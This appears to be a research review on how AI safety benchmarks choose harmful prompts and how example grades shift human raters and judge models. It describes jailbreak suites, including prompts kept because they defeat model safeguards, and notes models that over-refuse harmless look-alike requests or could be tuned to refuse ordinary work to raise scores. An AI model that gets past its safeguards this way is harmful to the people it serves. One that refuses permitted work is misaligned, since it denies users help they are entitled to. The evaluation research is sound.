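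Many of the people involved are also the same. Andy Zou, first author on the AdvBench paper, and Mantas Mazeika, first author on the competition paper, both helped design HarmBench. A small group's idea of a harmful request can therefore reach many later suites, much as an early precedent can produce a line of decisions that agree with it. This means that good results on several suites are not fully independent evidence of a model's safety.

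Suites often borrow prompts without the rules that the original designers used to grade the answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes a suite with 3,867 base prompts, of which 1,277 came unchanged from public datasets. The sources include HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and BeaverTails, which are all collections of harmful requests. A single judge model grades all the answers under one procedure. This makes results easier to compare within the suite, but a prompt chosen to suit one scorer may work less well with another.

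### What the filters favour

After collecting candidate cases, designers filter them, which can change what a typical harm looks like in the suite. Banerjee and colleagues used two filters for HarmEval. GPT-4 first judged whether each question raised ethical concerns. Perspective, a program that rates how toxic a text is, then scored the questions that passed, and the researchers kept only those with a score of 0.7 or higher.

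This rule favours offensive wording. A polite request for help in misleading investors could do far more damage than an insult, but would probably get a lower toxicity score. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* similarly notes that, when used to grade outputs, Perspective and tools like it concentrate on toxic and explicit content and often fail to flag malware, deception, physical harm and political campaigning. All four are among HEx-PHI's categories, so HarmEval's filter may remove the less abusive requests in several areas its policy list was supposed to cover.

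Souly and colleagues chose prompts for StrongREJECT whose answers a grader could check. Each prompt had to be specific, distinct from the others, and simple enough for a moderately capable model. A person with internet access also had to be able to write a good answer within an hour. Requests for instructions meet this standard easily, because the steps are either right or wrong. Harms that build up over a long conversation, or that depend on who is asking, would be much harder to include. The standard also fits some of StrongREJECT's categories better than others. For example, one sample prompt asks for a discriminatory advertisement, which has no factual answer to verify.

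Mazeika and colleagues reasoned that a model adds little danger if a search engine would do just as well, so for part of HarmBench they wrote 100 prompts that come with a specific background text and 110 that come with an image. One of the designers then spent ten minutes searching online for answers to each of 20 randomly chosen prompts from three sets. The searches succeeded for half of the AdvBench prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts with background text. The test was small, with one searcher and 20 prompts, but the difference is big enough to be convincing.

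The typical harm in StrongREJECT is therefore information a determined person could look up, while in this part of HarmBench it is help that is hard to get elsewhere. Both are reasonable to measure, and StrongREJECT's rule also makes the answers safe to publish. But a model that gives out textbook facts and is careful with anything specific would look worse on StrongREJECT than on HarmBench.

The selection rule for JailbreakBench is less strict. Chao and colleagues required each behaviour to be unique and achievable in text, which removes duplicates and impossible requests without favouring any particular style of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers agreed most closely on responses to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and least on responses to prompts from HarmEval. They attribute the difference to the selection rules.

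Designers also choose how many prompts each category gets. HEx-PHI has 30 in each, and StrongREJECT is nearly as even. Real requests are less evenly spread. Yu and colleagues use WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate that 5.93 percent of queries involve sexual content and 0.05 percent involve self-harm. On AIR 2024, Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 31.2 percent of the sexual content prompts and 2.2 percent of the self-harm prompts. The average failure rate is 16.7 percent if the two categories count equally and 31.0 percent if they are weighted by their estimated shares of real queries.

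Equal numbers of prompts per category are still useful for learning about each category separately, including rare harms, some of which may be much graver than common ones. The problem is the average across categories, which depends on a mix of prompts that the designers picked for convenience.

### What 210 suites have in common

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety suites to see how common such choices are. One author coded each suite and a second checked the results. The team recommends reading the results as trends rather than exact measurements.

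In 170 suites, the designers tested for known risks, defined in advance, typically using fixed prompts. Another 33 suites search for new forms of familiar risks, for example by automatically varying the prompts. Of the other suites, only five test for failures that researchers understand well but seldom treat as safety problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Suites for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email, have a similar bias. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 of them and found that they concentrate more on risks from outside, such as malicious instructions, than on those that arise within the agent.

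Pass or fail rates are the main or only measure in 166 of the 210 suites. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Coarse scales especially affect borderline cases. A graded scale allows a middle score for a doubtful response, but the designers of a pass-or-fail suite have to label it a pass or a fail, or leave it out.

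The review also found that 198 suites, or 94 percent, acknowledge some uncertainty, though most only mention it in a disclaimer. The figure includes any source of uncertainty, such as unstable model outputs or a limited sample of prompts, so fewer suites may disclose doubts about their labels. Only 72 suites specify which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues did not code whether designers had removed borderline items, so their review can't show how often this happens.

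### Dropping disputed cases

When Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, they noticed that many earlier prompts had a dual intent, meaning that people could make the same request for good or bad reasons. For example, someone who writes security software and someone who writes ransomware might both ask for encryption code. They removed or rewrote such prompts over several rounds of filtering, until it was highly unlikely that most people would want a model to comply for a benign reason.

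They argue that developers are unlikely to stop a model from writing encryption code, so it would be unwise to count that as a failure. If a suite did, its unsafe rate would partly measure usefulness, and a developer could improve the score by making the model refuse ordinary work. Under Souly and colleagues' rule, every provider forbids the behaviours tested, so no company can say that the suite is holding it to a rival's policy.

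The main argument is reliability. Suppose that a share *e* of a suite's verdicts are wrong at random. A model with a true unsafe rate *r* will then have, on average, this measured rate:

measured rate = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e

The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the share of verdicts that are wrong. With 5 percent of verdicts wrong, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 9. With 30 percent wrong, it shrinks to 4, and the designers would need many more prompts to detect it. Clear cases keep *e* small. When three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts for JailbreakBench, they agreed on about 95 percent.

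This calculation assumes that every response has a correct verdict and that raters sometimes miss it. On a disputed case, the raters may all have understood the response but disagree about what a chatbot should do. Removing the case makes the labels more consistent but does not resolve the disagreement. The chatbot will still receive such requests, and the suite will not help its developer decide how it should respond.

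The high agreement can also mislead people who use the scorer on other material. If raters agree on 95 percent of clear responses and 60 percent of disputed ones, and a fifth of the responses in ordinary use are disputed, overall agreement in ordinary use will be 88 percent, although someone who had seen only the results on the filtered suite would expect 95 percent. Most of the disagreements will be about the disputed responses.

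Dropping disputed items seems better to me than keeping them when a suite is used to rank models or attacks, because stable labels matter more for a ranking than complete coverage. The case for dropping them is weaker when the suite is meant to guide later verdicts, because those are the items where guidance would help raters and judge models most.

Designers can also keep both kinds of case and report the results separately. *GuidedBench*, another jailbreak suite, has a core set of 180 cases that the tested model families consistently refused, and it reports separately on 20 more from five topics on which companies' policies differ. This keeps the main score reliable while still showing readers how models handle the disputed topics. With only 20 disputed cases, though, each one accounts for five points of the second score.

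### Harmless look-alikes

Some designers choose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, contains a violent word but poses no danger. XSTest is the best-known suite of this type. When Chao and colleagues were choosing a judge for JailbreakBench, they took 100 harmless examples from XSTest to check whether the candidates would mistake them for harmful ones. One candidate, which only searched for certain phrases, wrongly flagged 64.2 percent of the harmless items in the full test of 300.

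JailbreakBench also includes look-alikes, pairing each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For instance, a request for help with a fraudulent charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic, yet it would get full marks on a suite with only the harmful requests.

A judge or a developer can learn from these pairs that alarming words don't make a request harmful. This is especially useful alongside a suite such as HarmEval, whose toxicity filter could give the opposite impression. The pairs help less with requests that people disagree about, because a good look-alike is easy to recognise as harmless. Chao and colleagues concede that a fraction of the partners in JailbreakBench are borderline and that providers might disagree about whether a model should refuse them,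 so a refusal isn't always a mistake. The choice of look-alikes also matters a great deal. According to work that Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite, the same model can refuse from 13 to 58 percent of the prompts, depending on the suite.

### Keeping the disagreement

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose disputed cases. They argue that existing datasets contain too many extreme examples and too few from the middle, where they expect systems to fail most often. They started with 5,692 prompts from AIR 2024 and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts to match a target mix, with 64 percent from the three middle levels of harm and 2 percent from the two extremes.

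One hundred people then rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters saw one anchor case for each end of the scale, a question about the weather for 0 and one about child trafficking for 100, and used their own values for everything in between. These anchors give raters almost no guidance on where to place a doubtful prompt, so they suit a study of how people differ but would be a poor choice for a suite that needs consistent verdicts.

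The intended levels of harm correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.59). Raters disagreed most from the middle of the scale to fairly high levels of harm, so the selection did find disputed prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues argue that this disagreement is systematic and comes partly from who the raters are. For example, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

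Their figures give this argument limited support. The raters' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent. The designers point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Much of the disagreement remains unexplained, and some of it may be noise. This is a reason to keep the individual ratings, because an average would hide both noise and real disagreement.

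PluriHarms can't directly replace the other suites because its raters judged only the prompts, and a question that sounds alarming can receive a safe answer. Collecting 100 ratings for each prompt is also expensive. But the ratings show disagreement that a pass-or-fail label can't record. A prompt that every rater scores 50 has the same average as one that half score 0 and half score 100, but a developer might reasonably treat the two differently.

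### Cases that models have already failed

StrongREJECT contains only prompts that leading models refused, and HEx-PHI leaves out categories in which they complied. Other designers choose prompts that models fail on. For example, *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts with HarmBench's requests and keeps the versions that defeat the safeguards of a few development models.

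*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests for failures outside safety. It consists of elementary tasks that people would expect a model to get right every time, yet models from several companies fail some of its examples. A model has to solve each task on repeated tries and in closely related versions, which is much harder than solving it once. A model with a 90 percent chance of being right on each independent try will get five in a row right only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

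Keeping only prompts that models have already failed prevents a suite from becoming too easy, but it also makes the suite a sample of known weaknesses, so the failure rate on it does not estimate how often a model fails in general. Scores also depend on which models were used to select the prompts. If most of the original mistakes came from one company's models, its later models may do worse than a rival's simply because nobody searched as hard for the rival's mistakes.

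For safety suites, the most useful feature of *Humanity's First Exam* may be that its tasks can be hard for models without their answers being in dispute. People find the tasks simple, so the designers could make the test demanding and still label it reliably. A safety suite could do the same with clearly harmful requests that models still fulfil. It would need another way to choose cases on which people disagree, because someone must decide what the right response is before a model's response can count as a failure.

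## How examples shift the judgments of human raters

People who judge whether a response is acceptable have usually just seen other responses, often with grades attached. Research on human judgment, most of it about lengths, prices and colours rather than chatbot answers, suggests that these earlier responses can change the decision in several ways. People's estimates move towards a number they have seen beforehand. They see a case as more or less extreme depending on the set it belongs to, and they can widen a category when its clear members become rare. People who write new cases also copy the examples in their instructions. Schools nevertheless deliberately show graded examples to their raters, with some success.

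### Numbers seen beforehand

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

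The anchoring index expresses this pull as a single number:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Here the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for everyone else.

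The anchoring effect replicates well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with 36 groups of participants. Before estimating the height of Mount Everest, for example, participants received a figure that was clearly too high or too low. Every group showed a significant effect on every question. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study, which used a different design.

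The wheel of fortune experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of anchoring effects, since other research gives smaller figures. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. The effect seems to be weaker or absent when the number is random, when people merely happen to see it, or when it measures something other than what they are estimating. Incentives and training against the bias also seem to reduce the effect, contrary to what Tversky and Kahneman found. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

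Anchors also shift the judgments of experts. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, reports that experienced trial judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer when the prosecutor demanded 34 months than when he demanded 12, an anchoring index of about 0.35. Part of this shift could be reasonable, because a prosecutor's demand may contain some information about the case. The anchors in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007) contained no such information. Doctors in that study put the chance of a blood clot in the lungs at 23 percent after a low anchor and 53 percent after a high one, and making them accountable for their answers did not reduce the effect. However, their choice of treatment did not differ between the two conditions.

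This last finding matters for the design of rating scales. If raters give a number and a program applies a threshold to it, any shift in the number can change the verdict. The examples may affect the verdict less if raters choose directly between "safe" and "unsafe", as the doctors chose a treatment.

### Why a number has this effect

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of anchoring, and the answer affects what would protect a rater from it.

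The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People move away from the anchor and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who would accept any figure between 25 and 45 percent for the African countries will stop at 45 if she starts from 65, and at 25 if she starts from 10. If this is right, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was half or twice the true length. A time limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds, but the anchoring effect was not significantly larger. However, participants with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others, so the test is weaker than it looks.

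A second theory, selective accessibility, holds that comparing something with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone who has just considered whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres would think of reasons it might be very tall, and these would still influence her own estimate. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in a record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat an early study of this idea, and it failed.

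According to the scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use numbers. After 800 metres, 300 metres seems short, so a person needs a larger number to express the height they have in mind. Bahník (2021) tested this in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. 512 people compared each of 13 objects with a random number from 1 to 1,000 metres, and only then estimated the size of all 13. Twelve other questions, all in metres, stood between each anchor and its estimate. If the anchor worked by distorting the scale, these questions should have overwritten the distortion. Yet estimates still differed by about 234 metres between the lowest and highest anchors, an anchoring index of about 0.23. The anchor for the preceding object had no clear effect.

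Bahník considers his results compatible with selective accessibility and perhaps with adjustment, if participants remembered their anchors. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as already refuted, but expect the best future theory to involve some form of adjustment. People may also take the number as a hint, although experimenters usually try to rule this out by telling them that it is random.

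Bahník found that each anchor kept influencing estimates of its own object, which is the most useful part of the result for rating. If a rater sees a suggested grade for a response, it may still influence her rating of that response a dozen responses later. A grade she has just given to a different response probably matters less, since Bahník found that the preceding estimate had a small and uncertain influence. Anchoring should therefore be a greater concern in a suite that shows raters a program's provisional verdict than in one that shows them unlabelled responses in random order.

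Designers can't easily solve the problem by hiring people who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing measures do not reliably identify who is more susceptible.

### The range and the ranking

Examples also influence raters when they carry no numbers. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci published in 1965, describes how people rate an item that they see as part of a set. They partly consider where it lies between the lowest and highest items, and partly how many items lie below it:

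judgment = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank

Both terms run from 0 to 1. For an item of severity s in a set of N items,

position in the range = (s − lowest severity) ÷ (highest severity − lowest severity)

rank = (number of the item's place, counting from the lowest − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

The weight w is about 0.5 in experiments, according to Pollock, in *theories of contextual judgement*.

Suppose raters see a response with a severity of 4. Its position in the range is (4 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or 0.33, in a set that runs from 1 to 10, and (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.75, in a set that runs from 1 to 5. The table adds the rank and converts the judgment, which runs from 0 to 1, to a grade from 1 to 5. The four sets are invented.

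| Severities in the set | Position in the range | Rank | Judgment (w = 0.5) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, one of each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 1 to 5, one of each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| Mostly mild: 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 10 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 3.4 |
| Mostly severe: 1, 4, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

If the suite counts grades of 4 and above as unsafe, the same response fails only in the second set.

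Examples at both ends of the scale fix the range of a set but not how each item ranks within it. The last two sets have the same lowest and highest items, yet the grades differ by about one and a half points. If most responses in a training set are flagrant, as most prompts in many safety suites are, raters would therefore be more lenient towards borderline responses, unless the responses they grade next soon replace the training set as their standard of comparison. The ratings in PluriHarms, the collection of disputed prompts, might also have been different if more of its prompts had been severe, even with the same example at each end of the scale.

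The theory has support beyond the usual laboratory judgments of lights and weights. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied it to evaluations of hypothetical students, changing the mix of exam scores that the judges saw. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* describes similar findings about products. People evaluate a product differently if the researcher adds one that costs more than all the others or several that cost about the same.

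These contrast effects work in the opposite direction from anchoring. Raters who have just seen a severe case judge a milder one as milder still, whereas raters who have just seen a high number give a higher number next. A graded example contains both a case and a number, so a very harmful response marked "5" could lower the next grade by contrast or raise it by anchoring. Neither line of research shows which effect will be stronger in safety rating. To find out, a designer would have to show some raters the example with its grade and others the same example without it.

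### When clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied how people's judgments change when the mix of examples shifts during a task. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half the dots came from the blue part of the spectrum throughout for some participants, while for the others that share fell in stages to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

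Participants widened the category "blue" as blue dots became rarer, even when they were warned of the change or were told to be consistent and paid for it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed the category. Levari and colleagues found the same widening when participants looked for threatening faces and when they decided whether research proposals were ethical. The last task is the closest to safety rating because participants applied a moral category to written descriptions.

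If safety raters behave like this, they will become stricter as models improve. In an invented example, 10 percent of a model's responses are flagrantly unsafe, another 10 percent are borderline, and raters fail all of the flagrant responses and 30 percent of the borderline ones. The measured unsafe rate is 10 + 3 = 13 percent. A new version gives flagrant responses only 2 percent of the time and borderline ones as often as before. By the old standard, its rate would be 2 + 3 = 5 percent. If the raters now fail half the borderline responses, the rate is 2 + 5 = 7 percent, and the developer sees an improvement of six points instead of eight. The error would be larger if the new model replaced flagrant responses with borderline ones, as a developer might hope.

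Range-frequency theory can account for the shift. When severe cases are rare, a borderline case ranks higher in severity among the cases the rater has seen, as in the "mostly mild" set above. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, presented at a conference in 2025, reports two experiments that replicated the colour result. Range-frequency theory and a rival theory about how people set their criteria both predicted the size and timing of the shift. In a further experiment, people judged how similar the colours were without naming them. Their judgments also depended on whether 50 or 90 percent of the colours came from one category, which suggests that the mix affects how people perceive the colours as well as how they name them.

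*Context-dependent categorization* treats Levari and colleagues' result as an instance of a wider pattern, in which people judge things in contrast to what they have recently experienced. For example, the smaller the squares people have just seen, the more likely they are to call a medium square large.

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that as cases became rare, people widened the category if nobody told them whether their answers were right. With feedback, they made the opposite error and tended to miss the rare cases. Safety raters seldom receive feedback on each response, so widening seems the greater risk for them. Designers of a suite could mix in responses with agreed labels and tell raters how they did, but they would also have to check that raters had not begun to miss real violations.

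The size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same for safety ratings as for dots. Participants had no written rule for classifying a dot between blue and purple, but AILuminate's raters can check whether financial advice contains a disclaimer. The number of other answers lacking one should hardly affect their verdict. The risk is greater for words such as "harmful" or "encouraging", which require more judgment. Raters affected this way are not choosing a new standard, whereas in criteria drift, graders change their criteria because the outputs have shown them something they had not considered.

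The suite's owners can check whether raters' standards have moved by giving them the same borderline responses at the start and end of a long project, without telling them that the responses are repeated. Any change in the verdicts will show how much of the change in the unsafe rate came from the raters, though it won't show whether rarity, fatigue or experience was responsible.

### Writers who copy their instructions

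Examples can also shape a suite before anyone grades an output. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks. The designers of each benchmark had hired online workers to write questions and given them instructions with an average of 8.4 examples. Parmar and colleagues looked for repeated phrases in the examples, combined similar ones, and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern.

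On average, 72.7 percent of a benchmark's instruction examples shared one dominant pattern. The same patterns appeared in about 60 percent of the questions workers wrote. For instance, all three examples for a task about event duration began with "how long", as did 87.6 percent of the questions in its test set. They could have asked "What is the duration of..." or "For how much time..." instead.

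Copied patterns were sometimes more common in the test questions than in the examples given in the instructions. In QUOREF, a benchmark about working out which person or thing a text refers to, 36 percent of the examples asked for a name in roughly the same words, and 60 percent of the test questions did. Four other benchmarks also repeated their own examples' pattern more often than the examples did. All five had relatively many examples, so adding more will not necessarily solve the problem if they are all alike.

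The matching patterns might simply reflect the natural way to ask about a topic. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. The share of "how long" questions was 68 percent with examples and 38 percent without, and the share following QUOREF's pattern was 32 percent with examples and 8 percent without. With examples, the number of different patterns also fell from 10 to 4 on the first task and from 9 to 5 on the second. "How long" therefore seems to be a natural way to ask about duration, but the examples made it much more common. The experiment was small, and its participants were students of language processing rather than online workers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

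Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their scores on test questions with and without the pattern. When trained only on patterned questions, the smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on patterned test questions and 42.2 on the others. Training on all the questions narrowed this gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. The larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4.

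The second comparison is the fairer estimate of how misleading ordinary scores are, because developers would normally use all the training data. If 62 percent of the test questions follow the pattern, the smaller models' overall score will be roughly 54.9, which is 2.5 points above their score on the rest. This overstatement is modest, and one benchmark showed the reverse. The models were also small by today's standards, and larger ones were less sensitive, so current models may do no worse on unusual wording than on familiar wording.

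The loss of variety would remain even if the scores were accurate. A safety suite whose writers all imitate the same few harmful requests will miss other ways of making those requests, as well as other harms. This is a practical concern because HarmBench modelled 200 of its prompts on earlier ones. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples, and checking for common phrases during the writing.

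Their evidence is about people who write questions, and does not show that raters copy examples when they grade. Raters might similarly pick up a superficial feature of the examples they see. If every unsafe example a rater trained on contained numbered steps, she might be more likely to fail a harmless recipe, or to pass dangerous advice written in plain prose. But the wording of benchmark questions can't show how often this happens.

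### Sample essays with agreed scores

School examiners train raters with example cases because the examples shift judgments. These examples, called anchor papers, are meant to move a rater from her own idea of a "3" to the committee's.

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Weigle, 1998) studied 16 raters of English essays at an American university before and after training. Half were new to the work. Before training, the new raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training brought the two groups closer together, but clear differences in severity remained. Most raters became more consistent with themselves, and training improved this consistency more than it improved agreement between raters.

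Examiners can correct a rater's scores if her errors are consistent. If she is always half a point too harsh, they can add half a point, but no such adjustment works if she is too harsh on one essay and too lenient on the next. Even consistent harshness is harder to correct when raters only mark responses "safe" or "unsafe", because an "unsafe" label doesn't show how close the response was to being marked "safe".

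Evidence on accuracy comes mostly from research on how managers assess employees. In frame-of-reference training, trainees rate sample performances, learn which ratings experts gave and why, and discuss the differences. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined earlier studies and found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a later review with more studies, put the gain at 0.50. Because the training also includes explanations and discussion, the whole gain can't be attributed to the examples alone.

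In these studies, "accurate" generally means close to the experts' ratings. This definition is sensible if the experts know what good work looks like. For a disputed safety case, higher accuracy means that raters have learned to agree with one particular panel, whose standard may be bad.

A simple model shows how agreement and accuracy can come apart. Suppose each rater's score contains an individual error, which varies independently from rater to rater, and a shared error, which the training examples give to everyone. The expected squared error of the average score from n raters is then

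(shared error)² + (size of individual error)² ÷ n

where the size of the individual error is its standard deviation. Say that untrained raters have individual errors of 1 point and no shared error. Training halves the individual errors to 0.5, but the sample essays are slightly wrong and push everyone 0.6 points too high.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1.00 | 0.61 |
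| Average of three raters | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Training makes each rater more accurate and makes the raters agree much more closely. But the average of three raters becomes less accurate, because averaging reduces their individual errors and not the error they share. The numbers are invented, and with good examples training would improve both rows. Still, a bad set of examples can do more harm to a suite that uses several raters for each response, as AILuminate did for its labelled data, than to one that uses a single rater. The usual agreement statistics would not reveal the problem, because they would improve.

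The committees that review samples for school assessments reduce this risk. Range-frequency theory also supports choosing samples from the full range of scores, so that every rater starts with the same lowest and highest cases. An independent panel would add a further safeguard by labeling some of the same responses without seeing the training examples, because errors in those examples would not affect its labels.

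### Evidence from safety and toxicity raters

Few studies have yet directly tested how examples affect people who rate AI outputs or toxic posts. A direct test would randomly assign raters to different sets of training examples, such as flagrant or borderline ones, and then compare their verdicts on the same responses. The closest recent studies used other designs.

All of PluriHarms's raters saw the same two examples, so the 2026 data can't show how other examples would have affected their ratings. In Chen and Zhang's 2025 experiment, showing people past cases only as examples did not significantly improve the accuracy of their toxicity ratings. This seems at first to conflict with the psychological research, in which even irrelevant material changes people's answers.

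The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Anchoring and range effects change where people place a case on a scale, but don't necessarily teach them why it belongs there. Chen and Zhang measured whether participants reproduced another group's judgments, which requires learning what that group cares about. A few examples might make safety raters stricter or more lenient without making them better at applying the standard. A randomized experiment could test this by measuring both how often raters judge outputs unsafe and how often they agree with a panel that had not seen the examples.

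## How graded examples and earlier scores shift a judge model

A judge model's graded examples are in its prompt, so researchers can change one example, grade the same outputs again and see which scores move. This would be slow and expensive with human raters, who keep their training examples in memory. One scored example hardly changes how well a judge ranks answers, but in one experiment a set of mostly favourable examples raised the share of accepted answers by 20 to 30 percentage points. A low score from an earlier round of grading also tends to lower the next one, even if the earlier score is random.

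### What goes into the prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge's prompt as a formula:

P = (T, I, [A], R)

T is the task description, I is the item to grade (usually a request and the response to it), and R is the rubric. The optional part in brackets, A, is a reference answer with its score. Graded examples of other responses would be another optional part. A program joins the parts into one text, which the judge model continues with a verdict.

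Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. If a judge has to answer "yes" or "no", its verdict can be whichever answer is more probable. The model calculates these probabilities from the preceding text, including any graded examples, so an example can change the verdict without changing the model's parameters.

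Suppose a designer gives the judge an answer that recommends a pension plan without a disclaimer, together with a grade of 2 out of 5. The judge now has an example of how to format its verdict and of what earns a 2. If the designer adds a nearly identical answer that has a disclaimer and a grade of 4, the pair also indicates that the disclaimer accounts for the difference in grade. Any set of examples also has a particular mix of high and low grades, which the designer may not have thought about.

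Many safety judges work without graded examples. The judge prompt that *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses for HarmBench, StrongREJECT and four other suites contains a short rule, the request, the response and an instruction to answer yes or no with a reason. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares twelve prompts that follow much the same pattern and share one definition of harm. By contrast, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores harm from 0 to 100 and includes scored examples in the prompt. One example response offers to explain the "legal steps" for building a bomb but gives no actual instructions, and it gets a 20. A judge with only the general rule could just as easily have scored it 5 or 40.

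### Adding one scored example

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether a scored example improves a judge. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a test for judges that pairs each question with four responses, one of them correct. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if it scored the correct response higher than each of the other three.

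For each question, a program randomly picked another question and added one of its responses to the judge's prompt, with a score that GPT-5.4 had given it. The response was either correct ("high") or rejected ("low"). A third version of the prompt included one of each, and a fourth included an example from a different category of question. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent.

| Example in the prompt | All questions, one score per response | All questions, mean of eight scores | Safety questions, one score per response |
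|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 | 87.3 |
| High | 72.4 | 81.0 | 87.7 |
| Low | 73.8 | 81.7 | 89.9 |
| One of each | 72.8 | 81.5 | 88.8 |
| Other category | 72.4 | 81.7 | 89.1 |

With a single score per response, the low example helped most, perhaps because a judge can tell a good response from a known bad one more easily than it can match a response to a known good one. An example from another category helped as much as a high one from the same category, which Lail and Markham take to mean that examples help the judge use the scale and convey little about the topic. Both readings are tentative, since the margin of error is about two points for all questions and three for the safety questions. With eight scores per response, the examples no longer help. Averaging removes most of the random variation that an example might have reduced, and it cuts ties from 20.4 to 4.5 percent of questions.

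A written instruction did better than any of the examples. When Lail and Markham added one sentence on what to look for in each category, such as whether the response refuses harmful requests, accuracy rose to 74.7 percent with one score and 83.6 percent with eight.

We can infer little about unsafe rates from these results, because the test depends only on how the judge ranks four responses. If an example lowered all four scores by a point, the same response would win and the accuracy would not change. In a suite with a fixed threshold, the same shift could turn many passes into failures. Li and colleagues noticed such a shift while using a judge to grade a financial adviser chatbot. When they added one example of a response worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated responses changed. They don't report the size of the change. They went on to study other parts of the prompt, including the score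 attached to a reference answer.

### Too many favourable verdicts

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) measured how the mix of verdicts among the graded examples in a judge's prompt affects the share of answers it accepts. Their judge, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer to a question about a video with the correct answer, then accepted ("yes") or rejected ("no") it. They had it judge the same 200 answers from each of two question sets repeatedly, changing only the four examples. Two people labelled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

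| Examples marked "yes" | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
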